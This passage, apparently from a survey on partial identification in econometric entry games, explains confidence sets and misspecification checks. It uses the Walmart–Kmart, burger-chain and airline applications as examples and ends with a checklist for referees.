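Canen and Song tested the approach on the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field until its repeal in 2014. Ciliberto and Tamer had reported the highest entry probabilities that their model allowed after a repeal. Canen and Song used only data from before the repeal to predict entry from its observed relationship with market characteristics, and these predictions performed well for Southwest and United. The comparison tests the prediction and the invariance condition together for one policy. In simulations where the selection rule changed, the true effect could fall outside the bounds, though only slightly when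 the policy change was small.

The approach cannot handle a merger or a new competitor, because no observed market has the new set of players. It applies to profit or welfare only when the distribution of observed actions determines them. In the entry game, that distribution does not determine joint profit, because different selection rules can produce the same entry data but different joint profits.

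### Choosing a method

| | Assumptions about the shocks | Covers welfare? | Must the analyst compute equilibria? | Sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kline and Tamer | A distribution, known or estimated with the payoffs | Yes | Yes, at least the best and worst at each draw | Yes, if the identified set is |
| Li | Moment restrictions, such as a median or variance | Yes, but the range may have no upper end | No, the equilibrium conditions are constraints | Yes for the moment closure |
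| Gu and colleagues | No particular distribution, but characteristics must be discrete | No | Yes, once for each cell | Yes |
| Canen and Song | Independent of the characteristics, or a control for the dependence | Only if observed actions determine it | No | One prediction if the data contain similar markets, otherwise bounds |

For a merger or welfare question, the choice is between the first two rows and depends on whether the analyst can defend a distribution for the shocks. For an entry rate under a small change in taxes or market size, the last row is the easiest place to start. It also provides a check on the model, because if the model and the invariance condition are both correct, the decomposition prediction must lie inside the range that Kline and Tamer's procedure gives with unrestricted selection. If the prediction falls outside that range by more than sampling error, the model,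 the invariance condition, or both are wrong.

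## Confidence sets, with the Walmart and Kmart entry data

The identified set is defined by the true choice probabilities, but an analyst observes only sample frequencies. When the bounds have closed forms, those frequencies are the only source of sampling error, because the generalised likelihoods on the other side of the inequalities can be calculated exactly from the parameters.

Putting the sample frequencies directly into the inequalities can rule out every parameter value, including the true one. In the running example with β = 0, the true probability of an empty market is 0.250, the highest the model allows. The sample frequency is higher than this in about half of all samples, and then no value of Δ satisfies the inequalities. Analysts therefore report a confidence set, a larger set that has a chosen probability, often 95 or 99 per cent, of containing its target.

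### Covering the whole set or each point in it

A confidence set can be built to cover the whole identified set or any single point in it. Suppose the identified interval for Δ₁ runs from −2.87 to −1.02, and the estimates of its two ends have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.10. To contain the whole interval in 95 per cent of samples, a confidence interval must cover both ends. Extending each estimated end outward by 1.96 standard errors achieves this, because each end is then covered with probability 0.975, and 0.975² is about 0.95. The typical result is −3.07 to −0.82.

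The confidence interval can be shorter if it only has to contain each point of the identified interval, taken separately, in 95 per cent of samples. It misses the lower end, −2.87, only when the estimate of that end is too high, so a margin of 1.645 standard errors is enough, and it almost never misses points in the middle. The typical confidence interval is then −3.03 to −0.86. The shorter margin works only because the identified interval is long compared with its sampling error. If the two ends coincided, the confidence interval could miss the single remaining point on either side, and a margin of 1.645 standard errors would cover it only about 90 per cent of the time. A good method for covering each point has to allow for this case.

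The true parameter is a single value, so covering each point is enough to judge whether, say, Δ₁ = −1 is consistent with the data. Covering the whole set suits an analyst who wants to learn about the set itself, such as a planner who wants a policy to work for every payoff consistent with the data. A method that covers the whole set also covers each point, but it gives a wider confidence set.

### Lower bounds on the log frequencies

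The procedure in the 2026 version of Koh's paper covers the whole outer set from the single-profile bounds. For the two-chain game it works as follows:

1. Sort the markets into cells with the same characteristics and count how often each profile occurs in each cell. Add half a market to every count, so that no frequency is zero and every logarithm exists.
2. Simulate the sampling errors of all the log frequencies together, and record the largest standardised error in each of 50,000 draws. Let c be the 99th percentile of these maxima.
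3. For each profile y and cell x with n_x markets, compute the lower bound
 ℓ(y, x) = log φ̂(y | x) − c · √[ (1 − φ̂(y | x)) / (n_x · φ̂(y | x)) ].
4. Replace the unknown log φ(y | x) in the inequalities by this number, so that θ passes if ℓ(y, x) ≤ log L_θ(y | x) for every y and x.
5. Compute the projection intervals with the convex programs described earlier, keeping only those values of σ (the scale of the common shock) at which some parameters pass.

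In large samples, there is a probability of about 99 per cent that all the lower bounds lie below the true log probabilities. When they do, every parameter value that satisfies the true inequalities also satisfies the loosened ones, so the confidence set contains the outer set, which in turn contains the sharp set. The problem stays convex because step 4 only replaces one constant with another. The analyst needs no upper confidence bounds because the model's inequalities limit the frequencies only from above.

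In the running example, we can divide a 5 per cent error probability equally among the four profiles, which gives c = 2.24. If 14 of 1,000 markets have both firms, the lower bound on the probability of that profile is 0.0077. If each one-firm profile occurs in 368 markets, the lower bound on the probability of each is 0.335. The table compares the resulting intervals for Δ₁ when β = 0 is known.

| Data | Interval for Δ₁ |
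|---|---|
| 1,000 markets | −3.73 to −0.71 |
| 100,000 markets | −2.96 to −0.99 |
| True probabilities | −2.87 to −1.02 |

### How cautious the earlier version was

The 2022 draft used a different confidence region, which put upper and lower limits on the frequencies, and accepted a parameter value if it fitted any frequencies in the region. Koh tested this version on 1,000 simulated samples of each size. The samples came from a game with β = 0 and Δ = −0.5 for both firms, and the test treated all four parameters as unknown. The nominal level was 95 per cent, but the confidence set contained the identified set in 99.5 to 99.8 per cent of samples. The table gives the average intervals.

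| Markets | β₁ | Δ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.91 to 0.82 | −1.99 to 0 |
| 500 | −0.64 to 0.58 | −1.87 to 0 |
| 2,000 | −0.42 to 0.38 | −1.41 to 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.30 to 0.27 | −1.15 to 0 |
| Unlimited | −0.22 to 0.19 | −0.95 to 0 |

Part of the excess comes from the margin of error, which was 2.24/(2√n) for every profile. That is about right for a profile that occurs in half of all markets but far too wide for a rare one. With 1,000 markets the margin is 0.035, more than twice the frequency of joint entry in the running example. The lower limit on that frequency would then be zero, so there would be no limit on how strongly competition could hurt firm 1. The newer margins shrink as the frequency falls, which is why the first row of the previous table has a finite lower end, −3.73.

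The newer version still has the rest of the excess, because its bounds have to hold for all the frequencies at once, although the interval for any one parameter usually depends on only a few of them.

### Walmart and Kmart in 2,065 counties

Koh applied the new procedure to the counties in Jia's study, using a simplified model in which each chain decides on each county separately and its stores do not benefit one another. Each chain's profit depends on population, retail sales per head, the urban share of the population, and whether the rival is present, with one competitive effect for both chains. Walmart's profit also depends on the distance to its headquarters in Bentonville and on whether the county is in the South, and Kmart's on whether the county is in the Midwest. With an intercept for each chain, the model has nine parameters, plus the scale of a common shock.

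Splitting the four continuous characteristics at their medians and keeping the regional indicators leaves 40 cells, with 52 counties each on average. Four profiles in 40 cells give 160 lower bounds, and c has to be about 3.8 for all of them to hold at the 99 per cent level. In a cell of average size, a profile observed in 37 per cent of counties has a lower bound of only about 18 per cent. Such loose bounds are the method's main drawback when the data are thin, and adding another characteristic would make them looser.

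The grid for σ ran from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. The values that passed went up to about 6.5, so the grid extended far enough. They imply a correlation between 0 and 0.93 for the two chains' total shocks.

Koh then looked for the sharp set by adding the event "exactly one chain enters" and recomputing c for the longer list of events. The problem is no longer convex, so Koh used the random search described earlier. The table compares the estimates of the competitive effect, in standard deviations of the total shock. Its third column shows what they imply for a chain that would enter with probability 50 per cent if its rival stayed out, assuming the total shock is logistic.

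| Method | Competitive effect | Chance of entry against the rival | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the number of entrants | −0.38 | 33% | – |
| Assumed order of moves | About −0.12 | 45% | – |
| Outer set, 99% | −0.95 to 0.00 | 15% to 50% | 112 seconds |
| Sampled sharp set, 99% | −0.86 to −0.10 | 17% to 45% | 14,061 seconds |

The entrant-count estimate is three times as large as the estimates that assume an order of moves, and all of them lie inside both intervals. Each estimate depends heavily on its assumption about selection. Both intervals also extend to much stronger competition than any of the point estimates. This is possible partly because the common shock draws the chains into the same counties, which can hide a strong competitive effect.

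The outer interval ends at zero, the largest effect Koh allows, so the outer set cannot rule out that the chains ignore each other. The sampled sharp set ends at −0.10 and so excludes zero. But when the effect is zero, the game has one equilibrium at every shock, so with the true probabilities the single-profile bounds would be as strong as the full list of events. The gap between −0.10 and 0 must therefore come from the sample or from the search.

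The −0.10 could be due to the sample, because the lower bound for the event "exactly one chain enters" is more precise than the separate lower bounds for its two profiles. In the running example with 1,000 markets, the two separate bounds add up to 0.67, while the bound for the event is 0.70. The −0.10 could also be due to the search, which may have missed points near the boundary. It is therefore weak evidence that competition matters, and a direct test of a zero effect would be better.

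Population and the urban share raise profits throughout both sets, and distance from Bentonville lowers Walmart's. Retail sales per head have a positive effect throughout the sampled sharp set, but the outer interval just includes zero. The two regional effects are less clear because their intervals include values close to zero. The outer set covers all the parameters together, so an analyst can assert its conclusions jointly at the 99 per cent level.

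That level assumes that the counties are independent. Jia found that a chain's nearby stores benefit each other, which suggests that neighbouring counties are not independent and that the true level is lower.

The sharp-set search took 125 times as long as the outer-set computation, but much of that ratio comes from using a random search instead of the solver Koh used for the airline markets. With two chains, it is practical to run both and compare the endpoints.

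### Three burger chains

The second application is a game that would be much harder to analyse by listing equilibria. McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's each choose no outlet, one outlet, or two or more in each of 55,158 urban census tracts in 2019. The 27 profiles and 16 cells give 432 inequalities. Each chain has its own intercept, coefficients for the number of eating places in the tract and for its other outlets in the county, and rate of diminishing returns. There are also six competitive effects, one for each ordered pair of chains, which brings the total to 18 payoff parameters.

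Many of the profiles are rare, so Koh replaced the normal approximation with exact binomial lower bounds, known as Clopper–Pearson bounds, and divided the 1 per cent error equally among the 432 inequalities. For a profile seen once in 1,000 markets, a normal approximation on the log scale with c = 2.24 gives a lower bound of about 0.00011, which is far higher than one observation can support. The exact bound at the same error rate is 0.000013. A profile that never occurs has an exact lower bound of zero and imposes no restriction. Exact bounds also remain valid in small samples.

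Finding the intervals took 7.8 hours of computing time, or 79 minutes on six parallel processes. Every competitive effect has the expected sign. A McDonald's outlet lowers Burger King's payoff by 0.28 to 0.51 standard deviations, and a Wendy's outlet lowers it by 0.07 to 0.41. The intervals overlap too much to rank the rivals. Ten more eating places raise each chain's payoff by about 0.5 to 0.6, but the data do not show that a chain gains from having other outlets in the county.

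Only values of σ from 9 to 20 passed, so the chains' total shocks have a correlation of at least 0.96. The coarse cells probably explain some of this. The number of eating places ranges from 0 to 311 but enters the model as two groups, so differences between tracts in the same group look like a shock that all three chains share. The grid ends at 20, so larger values of σ might also pass and widen the intervals. The 40 quantiles that approximate the common shock stop at 2.24 standard deviations, and the rarest profiles may depend on more extreme shocks. An analyst should repeat the calculation with a longer grid and more quantiles.

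### Other ways to allow for sampling error

Simultaneous bounds allow for sampling error in every inequality, including those with too much slack for it to matter. At Δ = −2 in the running example, the frequency of empty markets equals its upper limit, so any upward error looks like a violation. The frequency of (1,0) is 0.072 below its limit, nearly five standard errors in a sample of 1,000 markets, so sampling error is very unlikely to push it over.

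The penalised bootstrap of Botosaru and colleagues uses this distinction. To find how large the distance described earlier, between the data and what the model can produce at a parameter value, could be by chance, they resample the data and recompute it. They penalise events with slack so that these rarely affect the critical value. The test gives coverage for each point in the identified set and remains valid when some profiles have probability zero.

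The bootstrap uses the same linear programs as the distance, so it can handle mixed equilibria and restrictions on the selection rule. But it tests one parameter value at a time, whereas Koh's convex programs compute the endpoints of the interval directly. Botosaru and colleagues simulate repeated yes-or-no choices by individuals, so it is less clear how the test performs on entry data.

Neither method suits a game with dozens of firms, because there are too many profiles to estimate the frequency of each. Li and Henry (2026), in *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models*, instead summarise the data by a simple regression, such as each firm's entry decision on market characteristics. The regression need not be a correct model. A parameter value passes if some selection rule could have produced regression results like the observed ones, after allowing for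 sampling error. The test uses one weight per regression equation. For given weights, it takes the equilibrium with the lowest weighted score at each shock, which leaves a small, concave problem of choosing the weights.

The test covers each point but generally loses information. Suppose that, in the running example, an analyst summarises the data by the two firms' entry rates, both 0.382. If the analyst knows that β = 0, this loses nothing, because the two rates always add up to 0.75 plus the probability of joint entry. If β is unknown, the same rates also fit two firms that ignore each other and each enter with probability 0.382. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs the frequency of joint entry, which is 0.014 if the firms compete and 0.146 if they ignore each other. In simulations with 100 potential entrants, Li and Henry found that adding rivals' characteristics to the regressions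 substantially shortened the intervals for the effects of competition.

Testing one parameter value in that game took one to three seconds with 5,000 observations. Searching over 100,000 values would take between 1 and 3.5 days on a single processor thread.

Kline and Tamer (2016) propose a Bayesian approach that needs no critical value. The analyst draws frequencies from their posterior distribution, computes the identified set for each draw, and reports, for instance, the probability that the whole set lies below zero. The prior covers only the frequencies, not the payoffs. Koh recommends this approach to analysts who find projected confidence sets too conservative, since fast programs make it practical to compute a set for every draw. At 112 seconds per set, 1,000 draws for the Walmart and Kmart game would take about 31 hours.

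However, a draw may rule out every parameter value. In the running example with β = 0 known, this happens whenever the drawn frequency of empty markets exceeds 0.250, which occurs in about half of the draws. With 160 inequalities and about 50 counties per cell, it could happen in most draws. The approach therefore works best with a few cells that each contain many observations.

### A test that is valid in any sample

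All these methods except the exact binomial bounds and the Bayesian sets rely on large-sample approximations. Kaido and Zhang avoid them with a test based on a likelihood ratio:

1. Split the markets into two halves, and estimate the parameters from the first half by any method.
2. For each parameter value that the hypothesis allows, find the distribution of profiles that the model permits and that is hardest to distinguish from the estimate. Use it as the likelihood for that value.
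3. Divide the likelihood of the second half at the estimate by the highest likelihood that the hypothesis can reach there.
4. Swap the halves, average the two ratios, and reject the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if the average exceeds 20.

In the entry game, step 2 has a formula. Suppose the hypothesis is β = 0 and Δ = −2, and we estimate that exactly one firm enters in 0.736 of markets and that it is firm 1 in 70 per cent of those. The estimated probability of (1,0) is then 0.515, but the hypothesis allows at most 0.440, so the likelihood uses 0.440. If we instead estimated that firm 1 was the entrant in half of these markets, the probability would be 0.368, which the hypothesis allows, so the likelihood would use 0.368.

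The threshold of 20 comes from Markov's inequality, which implies that a positive quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 20 at most 5 per cent of the time. If the hypothesis is true, the ratio has an average of at most 1. In the example, a market with (1,0) multiplies the ratio by 0.515/0.440 = 1.17, and a market with (0,1) multiplies it by 0.75. The 0.440 is the highest probability of (1,0) that the hypothesis permits, so any other selection rule would make the average smaller. The argument applies market by market, so the selection rule can differ from one market to the next.

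The same likelihood-ratio test gives a confidence interval for one parameter or for a counterfactual entry probability. In simulations with 25 combinations of characteristics and an average of at most 12 markets per combination, it still had useful power. A standard bootstrap test ran into computational problems with samples that small. In samples of several thousand, the two tests had similar power. The likelihood-ratio test took 14 seconds, against 42 seconds for the bootstrap test on 16 processor cores.

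However, the test is cautious. In the simulations, it almost never rejected a true hypothesis, although a 5 per cent test may do so in one sample out of 20. Step 2 also needs the full list of event inequalities, which limits the test to games with few profiles unless the analyst can shorten the list.

| Method | What it covers | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Koh | The whole outer set | Games with many parameters, when the analyst wants intervals quickly |
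| Botosaru and colleagues | Each point | Mixed equilibria or a restricted selection rule |
| Li and Henry | Each point | Games with dozens of firms |
| Kline and Tamer's Bayesian sets | The whole set, as a posterior probability | Few, well-filled cells |
| Kaido and Zhang | Each point, in samples of any size | Thin cells, continuous characteristics, or selection that varies across markets |

The last method suits testing whether the competitive effect between Walmart and Kmart could be zero, which the two sets left open. With no competitive effect, every county has a single equilibrium, so the hypothesis has an ordinary likelihood and step 2 is trivial. Kaido and Zhang simulated a test of this hypothesis in a game where the two competitive effects were the only unknowns. With 200 markets, the test detected an effect of about half a standard deviation 99 per cent of the time, but an effect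 of 0.14 only about 6 per cent of the time. The county data have ten times as many markets, which helps, but the model also has eight other payoff parameters and a common shock to estimate, which would reduce the test's power against an effect as small as 0.10.

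## Signs that an identified set is wrong or misleading

The methods described so far give the right answer only if the model is correct and the computer has found the whole set. When either condition fails, the set may be empty or suspiciously small, differ from another analyst's set, or change with choices that should not matter.

### The set is empty

An identified set is empty when no parameter value fits the data under any selection rule. Li, Kédagni and Mourifié (2024), in *Discordant relaxations of misspecified models*, call a model misspecified when its identified set is empty at the true choice probabilities. In practice, an empty set may instead result from sampling noise, simulation noise or a solver that stopped too early. Payoffs for which some shocks have no pure equilibrium can also violate the event inequalities.

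In the running example with β = 0 for both firms, the model predicts that exactly 0.250 of markets are empty. Suppose the observed frequency is 0.270. With 1,000 markets the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 markets it is about 15, and the model is wrong. A confidence set applies this comparison to all the inequalities together. If the model is correct, a valid 99 per cent confidence set is empty in at most 1 per cent of samples, so an empty one is strong evidence against the model, provided the solver's search was thorough.

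When the identified set is empty, the analyst has to relax at least one assumption. Li and colleagues suggest listing the assumptions and finding every way to drop just enough of them to make the set nonempty, so that restoring any dropped assumption would make it empty again. The union of the resulting sets is their misspecification robust bound.

Suppose the 0.270 share of empty markets is exact, both firms enter in 0.014 of markets, and the one-firm profiles are equally frequent. If the analyst drops β₁ = 0, β₁ must be −0.16 to match the data, and Δ₁ lies between −2.52 and −0.76. If the analyst drops β₂ = 0 instead, Δ₁ lies between −2.94 and −1.25. The union, −2.94 to −0.76, is entirely negative, so competition hurts firm 1 whichever of the two assumptions is wrong. That conclusion depends on which assumptions the analyst considers dropping. Normal shocks with a correlation of about 0.13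 would also leave 0.270 of markets empty, so an analyst who doubts independence should add that case.

### The set is surprisingly small

An identified set often becomes narrow before it becomes empty. Suppose both firms have the same positive β, but the analyst assumes β = 0 and uses only the four single-profile bounds with a common Δ. In each row of the table, both firms enter in 0.014 of markets and the two one-firm profiles are equally frequent.

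| True β | True Δ | Reported interval for Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 to −1.02 |
| 0.3 | −2.30 | −2.00 to −1.42 |
| 0.5 | −2.50 | −2.00 to −1.68 |
| 0.7 | −2.70 | −2.00 to −1.95 |
| 0.75 | −2.75 | Empty |

The narrowest identified set is almost the most misleading one. The frequency of joint entry fixes the lower end at −2. As β rises, markets with exactly one firm become more common. Under the analyst's model, only stronger competition can explain this, so the upper end falls until it crosses the lower end.

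Andrews and Kwon (2024), in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, show that standard confidence sets can be misleadingly narrow when the identified set is empty, a problem they call spurious precision. They also find that specification tests, which check whether any parameter value fits, have little power against a range of wrong models, so a model that passes may still be wrong.

Two checks would reveal the problem with the fourth row. The first is to add the events that the outer set leaves out. Under the analyst's model, at least one firm enters in at most 0.750 of markets, but in the data at least one firm enters in 0.890 of them. The second is to simulate data from a parameter value inside the reported interval and compute the interval again. If β were 0 and Δ were −1.97, the single-profile bounds would give −1.97 to −1.02, an interval about 20 times as wide as the reported one.

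### Two outer sets disagree

Two analysts with the same model and data can reach incompatible conclusions if they use different inequalities. Suppose β = 0 everywhere, but Δ is −3 in small towns and −1 in large ones. Both analysts assume Δ is the same in all towns and use single-profile bounds.

| Markets used | Interval for Δ |
|---|---|
| Small towns | −3.00 to −1.09 |
| Large towns | −1.00 to −0.74 |
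| Equal numbers of both, merged into one cell | −1.43 to −0.91 |
| Both, in separate cells | Empty |

Each of the first three intervals would contain the true Δ if the model were correct. An analyst who computed only one of them would see nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues prove that the data refute a model of this kind, making the set from the full list of inequalities empty, exactly when two shorter lists give non-empty sets with no parameter value in common. The theorem requires that each inequality, taken alone, holds for some parameter value. Entry games meet this condition if every profile has a probability bounded away from zero in all markets and the payoffs are flexible enough to make any profile almost certain.

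With finitely many inequalities, the proof imposes them one at a time until no parameter value is left. The set just before the last step and the set defined by the last inequality alone are both non-empty, but they do not overlap. The theorem also covers any outer set already computed. If the model is refuted, finitely many further inequalities will tighten that set until it is disjoint from some other non-empty outer set.

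In a numerical example with three firms, each firm loses 1 for every rival that enters. In the game that generates the data, firm 1 also suffers an extra loss when both rivals are present, but the analyst's model omits it. As this loss grows, the identified set for firm 2's effect on firm 1 from Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds shrinks and eventually excludes the true value of 1. Two other selections of event inequalities give one higher set and one lower set. Once the extra loss exceeds 0.4, the three sets have no value in common. They also imply different probabilities that exactly one of the remaining firms enters when firm 3 leaves the market.

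Li and colleagues advise using the sharp set wherever possible, and otherwise building several outer sets in different ways and comparing them. If any of these sets are disjoint, the model is wrong, unless sampling error explains the gap. Overlap is weaker evidence in the model's favor, because outer sets that have not been computed may still conflict.

Koh accepts the warning but defends outer sets as a first screen, as long as the analyst labels them as not sharp. This is sound if the analyst then tests the remaining points against the other events. The label alone doesn't help, because a reader who knew that the interval from −2.00 to −1.95 was an outer set would still be misled into expecting it to contain the true value.

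Li and colleagues exempt sets that come from weaker assumptions about behaviour. For example, the set under correlated equilibrium is the sharp set of a weaker model, so it has a clear meaning even if firms do not play Nash equilibrium.

### The reported interval is too short

A random search understates parameter ranges more as the number of parameters grows, because the corners of the identified set contain very little of its volume. For example, if nine non-negative parameters sum to at most 1, the true maximum of each is 1, but a given parameter exceeds t in only a fraction (1 − t)⁹ of the set. Among 10,000 points drawn evenly from the set, the largest value of that parameter is typically about 0.65. Ten million points typically reach 0.84, and reaching 0.95 would take about 350 billion.

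The search in the Walmart and Kmart game also used 10 million points for nine parameters. It may have done better than even sampling, but the number of points alone doesn't guarantee that.

Other calculations err in a predictable direction as well.

| Calculation | Likely error in the interval |
|---|---|
| Range of the points accepted by a search | Too short |
| Local solver on a non-convex problem | Too short |
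| Grid over the scale of the common shock | Too short |
| Policy range from a few parameter values | Too short |
| Convex programs on the single-profile bounds | Too long |
| Policy range with fractional entry decisions | Too long |

The direction matters because the evidence an analyst needs depends on the claim. To show that the data cannot rule out a zero effect of competition, the analyst needs only one verified parameter value with a zero effect, even if the search was poor. To show that the data do rule it out, the analyst needs an interval that is certain not to be too short. The sampled interval for Walmart and Kmart does not meet that standard.

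One test that takes little compute is to start a solver from the most extreme accepted points and use it to push each parameter further. If the interval grows noticeably, the search had not finished. The interval can't grow past the outer interval from the convex programs.

### The results depend on the cells or the shocks

Merging cells averages their frequencies, which can hide a conflict, as it did when merging small and large towns turned an empty set into an interval from −1.43 to −0.91. Splitting cells leaves fewer markets in each, which weakens the restrictions on payoffs. Suppose a cell contains two markets, both with firm 1 alone, and the analyst uses the procedure from the Walmart and Kmart study, with its critical value of 3.8. The lower confidence bound is about 0.08 for that profile and 0.0001 for each of the others, so the cell restricts payoffs very little. A cell with no markets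 doesn't restrict them at all. If large towns are rare, the estimates may therefore describe only small towns, even though the model covers both.

Analysts should report the number of markets in each cell and repeat the calculation with at least one coarser and one finer division, because a result that holds only at the median split is fragile.

The shape of the shock distribution may matter less than expected. In the running example with β = 0, replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one with the same standard deviation moves the lower end of the interval for Δ₁ from −2.87 to −2.92 and the upper end from −1.02 to −1.14. Correlation between the firms' shocks can matter far more, since ignoring it can exclude the true payoffs from the identified set. Predictions about rare outcomes or profits also depend more on the shape of the tails.

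An analyst who doubts the distribution can replace it with moment restrictions, but this leads to the very wide ranges found earlier. Li describes an intermediate approach by Christensen and Connault that bounds a prediction over all distributions within a chosen distance of a benchmark. The analyst can increase the distance to see how quickly the conclusion weakens, though the method needs conditions on the distribution's tails.

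### A target that exists even when the model is wrong

If no parameter value fits, the analyst can still ask which values come closest. Kaido and Molinari define the pseudo-true set as the values of θ that minimise

E_x [ min over q in Q_θ(x) of Σ_y φ(y | x) · log( φ(y | x) / q(y) ) ],

where Q_θ(x) contains every distribution of profiles that the model can produce at θ by varying the selection rule. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q matches the observed probabilities and positive otherwise. If the model is correct, the minimum is zero and the pseudo-true set is the sharp identified set.

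In the fourth row of the table on spurious precision, the true Δ is −2.7 but the pseudo-true value is −2.10. With β fixed at 0, the model fits best when it matches the share of non-empty markets that have two firms, which is 1.6 per cent. The pseudo-true value is also −2.10 in the last row, where the single-profile bounds give an empty set. It is therefore a stable target, but it is the best approximation within a wrong model and can be far from the truth. An analyst who wants the actual effect of competition still has to find the wrong assumption.

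The pseudo-true set can also keep its width when the model is misspecified. In one of Kaido and Molinari's examples, competition is stronger in some markets than in others, but the analyst has only an imperfect indicator of which ones. Any error in the indicator, however small, makes the usual identified set empty, but the pseudo-true set remains an arc, as it is when the indicator is accurate.

They build a confidence set as follows:

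1. Estimate the choice probabilities, by cell frequencies or, with continuous characteristics, by a smooth regression.
2. At a trial value of θ, find the closest distribution in Q_θ(x). This is a convex problem. In the two-firm game it has a formula, which divides the probability of a single entrant between the firms in the observed proportions, as far as the model's limits allow.
3. For each market, compute the score, which is the slope in θ of the logarithm of the fitted probability of the observed profile. At a pseudo-true value the average score is zero.
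4. Keep θ if the average score is close enough to zero, using a critical value from the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters.

Small errors in step 1 have almost no effect on the average score, so the method can use continuous characteristics without grouping them into cells. The critical value is the same for every θ, so the method needs no bootstrap.

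Kaido and Molinari tested the method on simulated samples of 7,017 airline markets, in which an omitted variable made competition stronger in some markets. The table shows how often three tests rejected at the 5 per cent level. The first two tested a value in the pseudo-true set, and the second of these is a standard test of moment inequalities. The third tested the whole model using the selection rule, which a real analyst would not know.

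| Extra effect of competition | Score test | Standard inequality test | Specification test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 6.6% | – |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 37.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 74.6% | 49.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.4% | 96.4% | 91.6% |

In the last four rows, the inequality test is right to reject by its own standard, because no parameter value satisfies the inequalities. In the second and third rows, its confidence set shrinks and looks misleadingly precise, while the specification test gives little warning. The score test took about 0.25 seconds per parameter value, while the inequality test took one to 15 minutes.

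They also reanalysed 2010 data on American air routes, using the actual values of market size and of each carrier type's presence in a market. Earlier work had recorded only whether each was above its median. When other airlines served a route, greater presence barely raised the low-cost carriers' probability of entry until about the 62nd percentile, after which the probability rose quickly. A median split hides this pattern. An alternative method that used the split estimated a much larger effect of rivals, but it also used a different payoff function, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

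The method still searches a grid of parameter values, and it may keep values where the average score is zero but the divergence is not at its minimum. In its simplest form, it also requires the set of possible equilibria to have the same structure at every parameter value. In the entry game, this means assuming that competition has some effect, so the method cannot test whether the effect is zero. Using only some of the event inequalities also changes the target.

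### A checklist for referees

1. Does the study say whether each set is sharp or an outer set, and which events it uses?
2. If the set is an outer set, do other selections of events give overlapping results?
3. If the set is very small, how wide is it in data simulated from the fitted model?
4. Does the model fit the events whose probability it fixes, such as an empty market?
5. Did a search, a local solver or a convex program find the endpoints, and do the inner and outer intervals agree?
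6. How many markets are in each cell, and do the results survive a different division?
7. Do the conclusions hold with correlated shocks and another shock distribution?
8. If the model fails, does the study name the assumption it relaxes, or say that it estimates a pseudo-true set?
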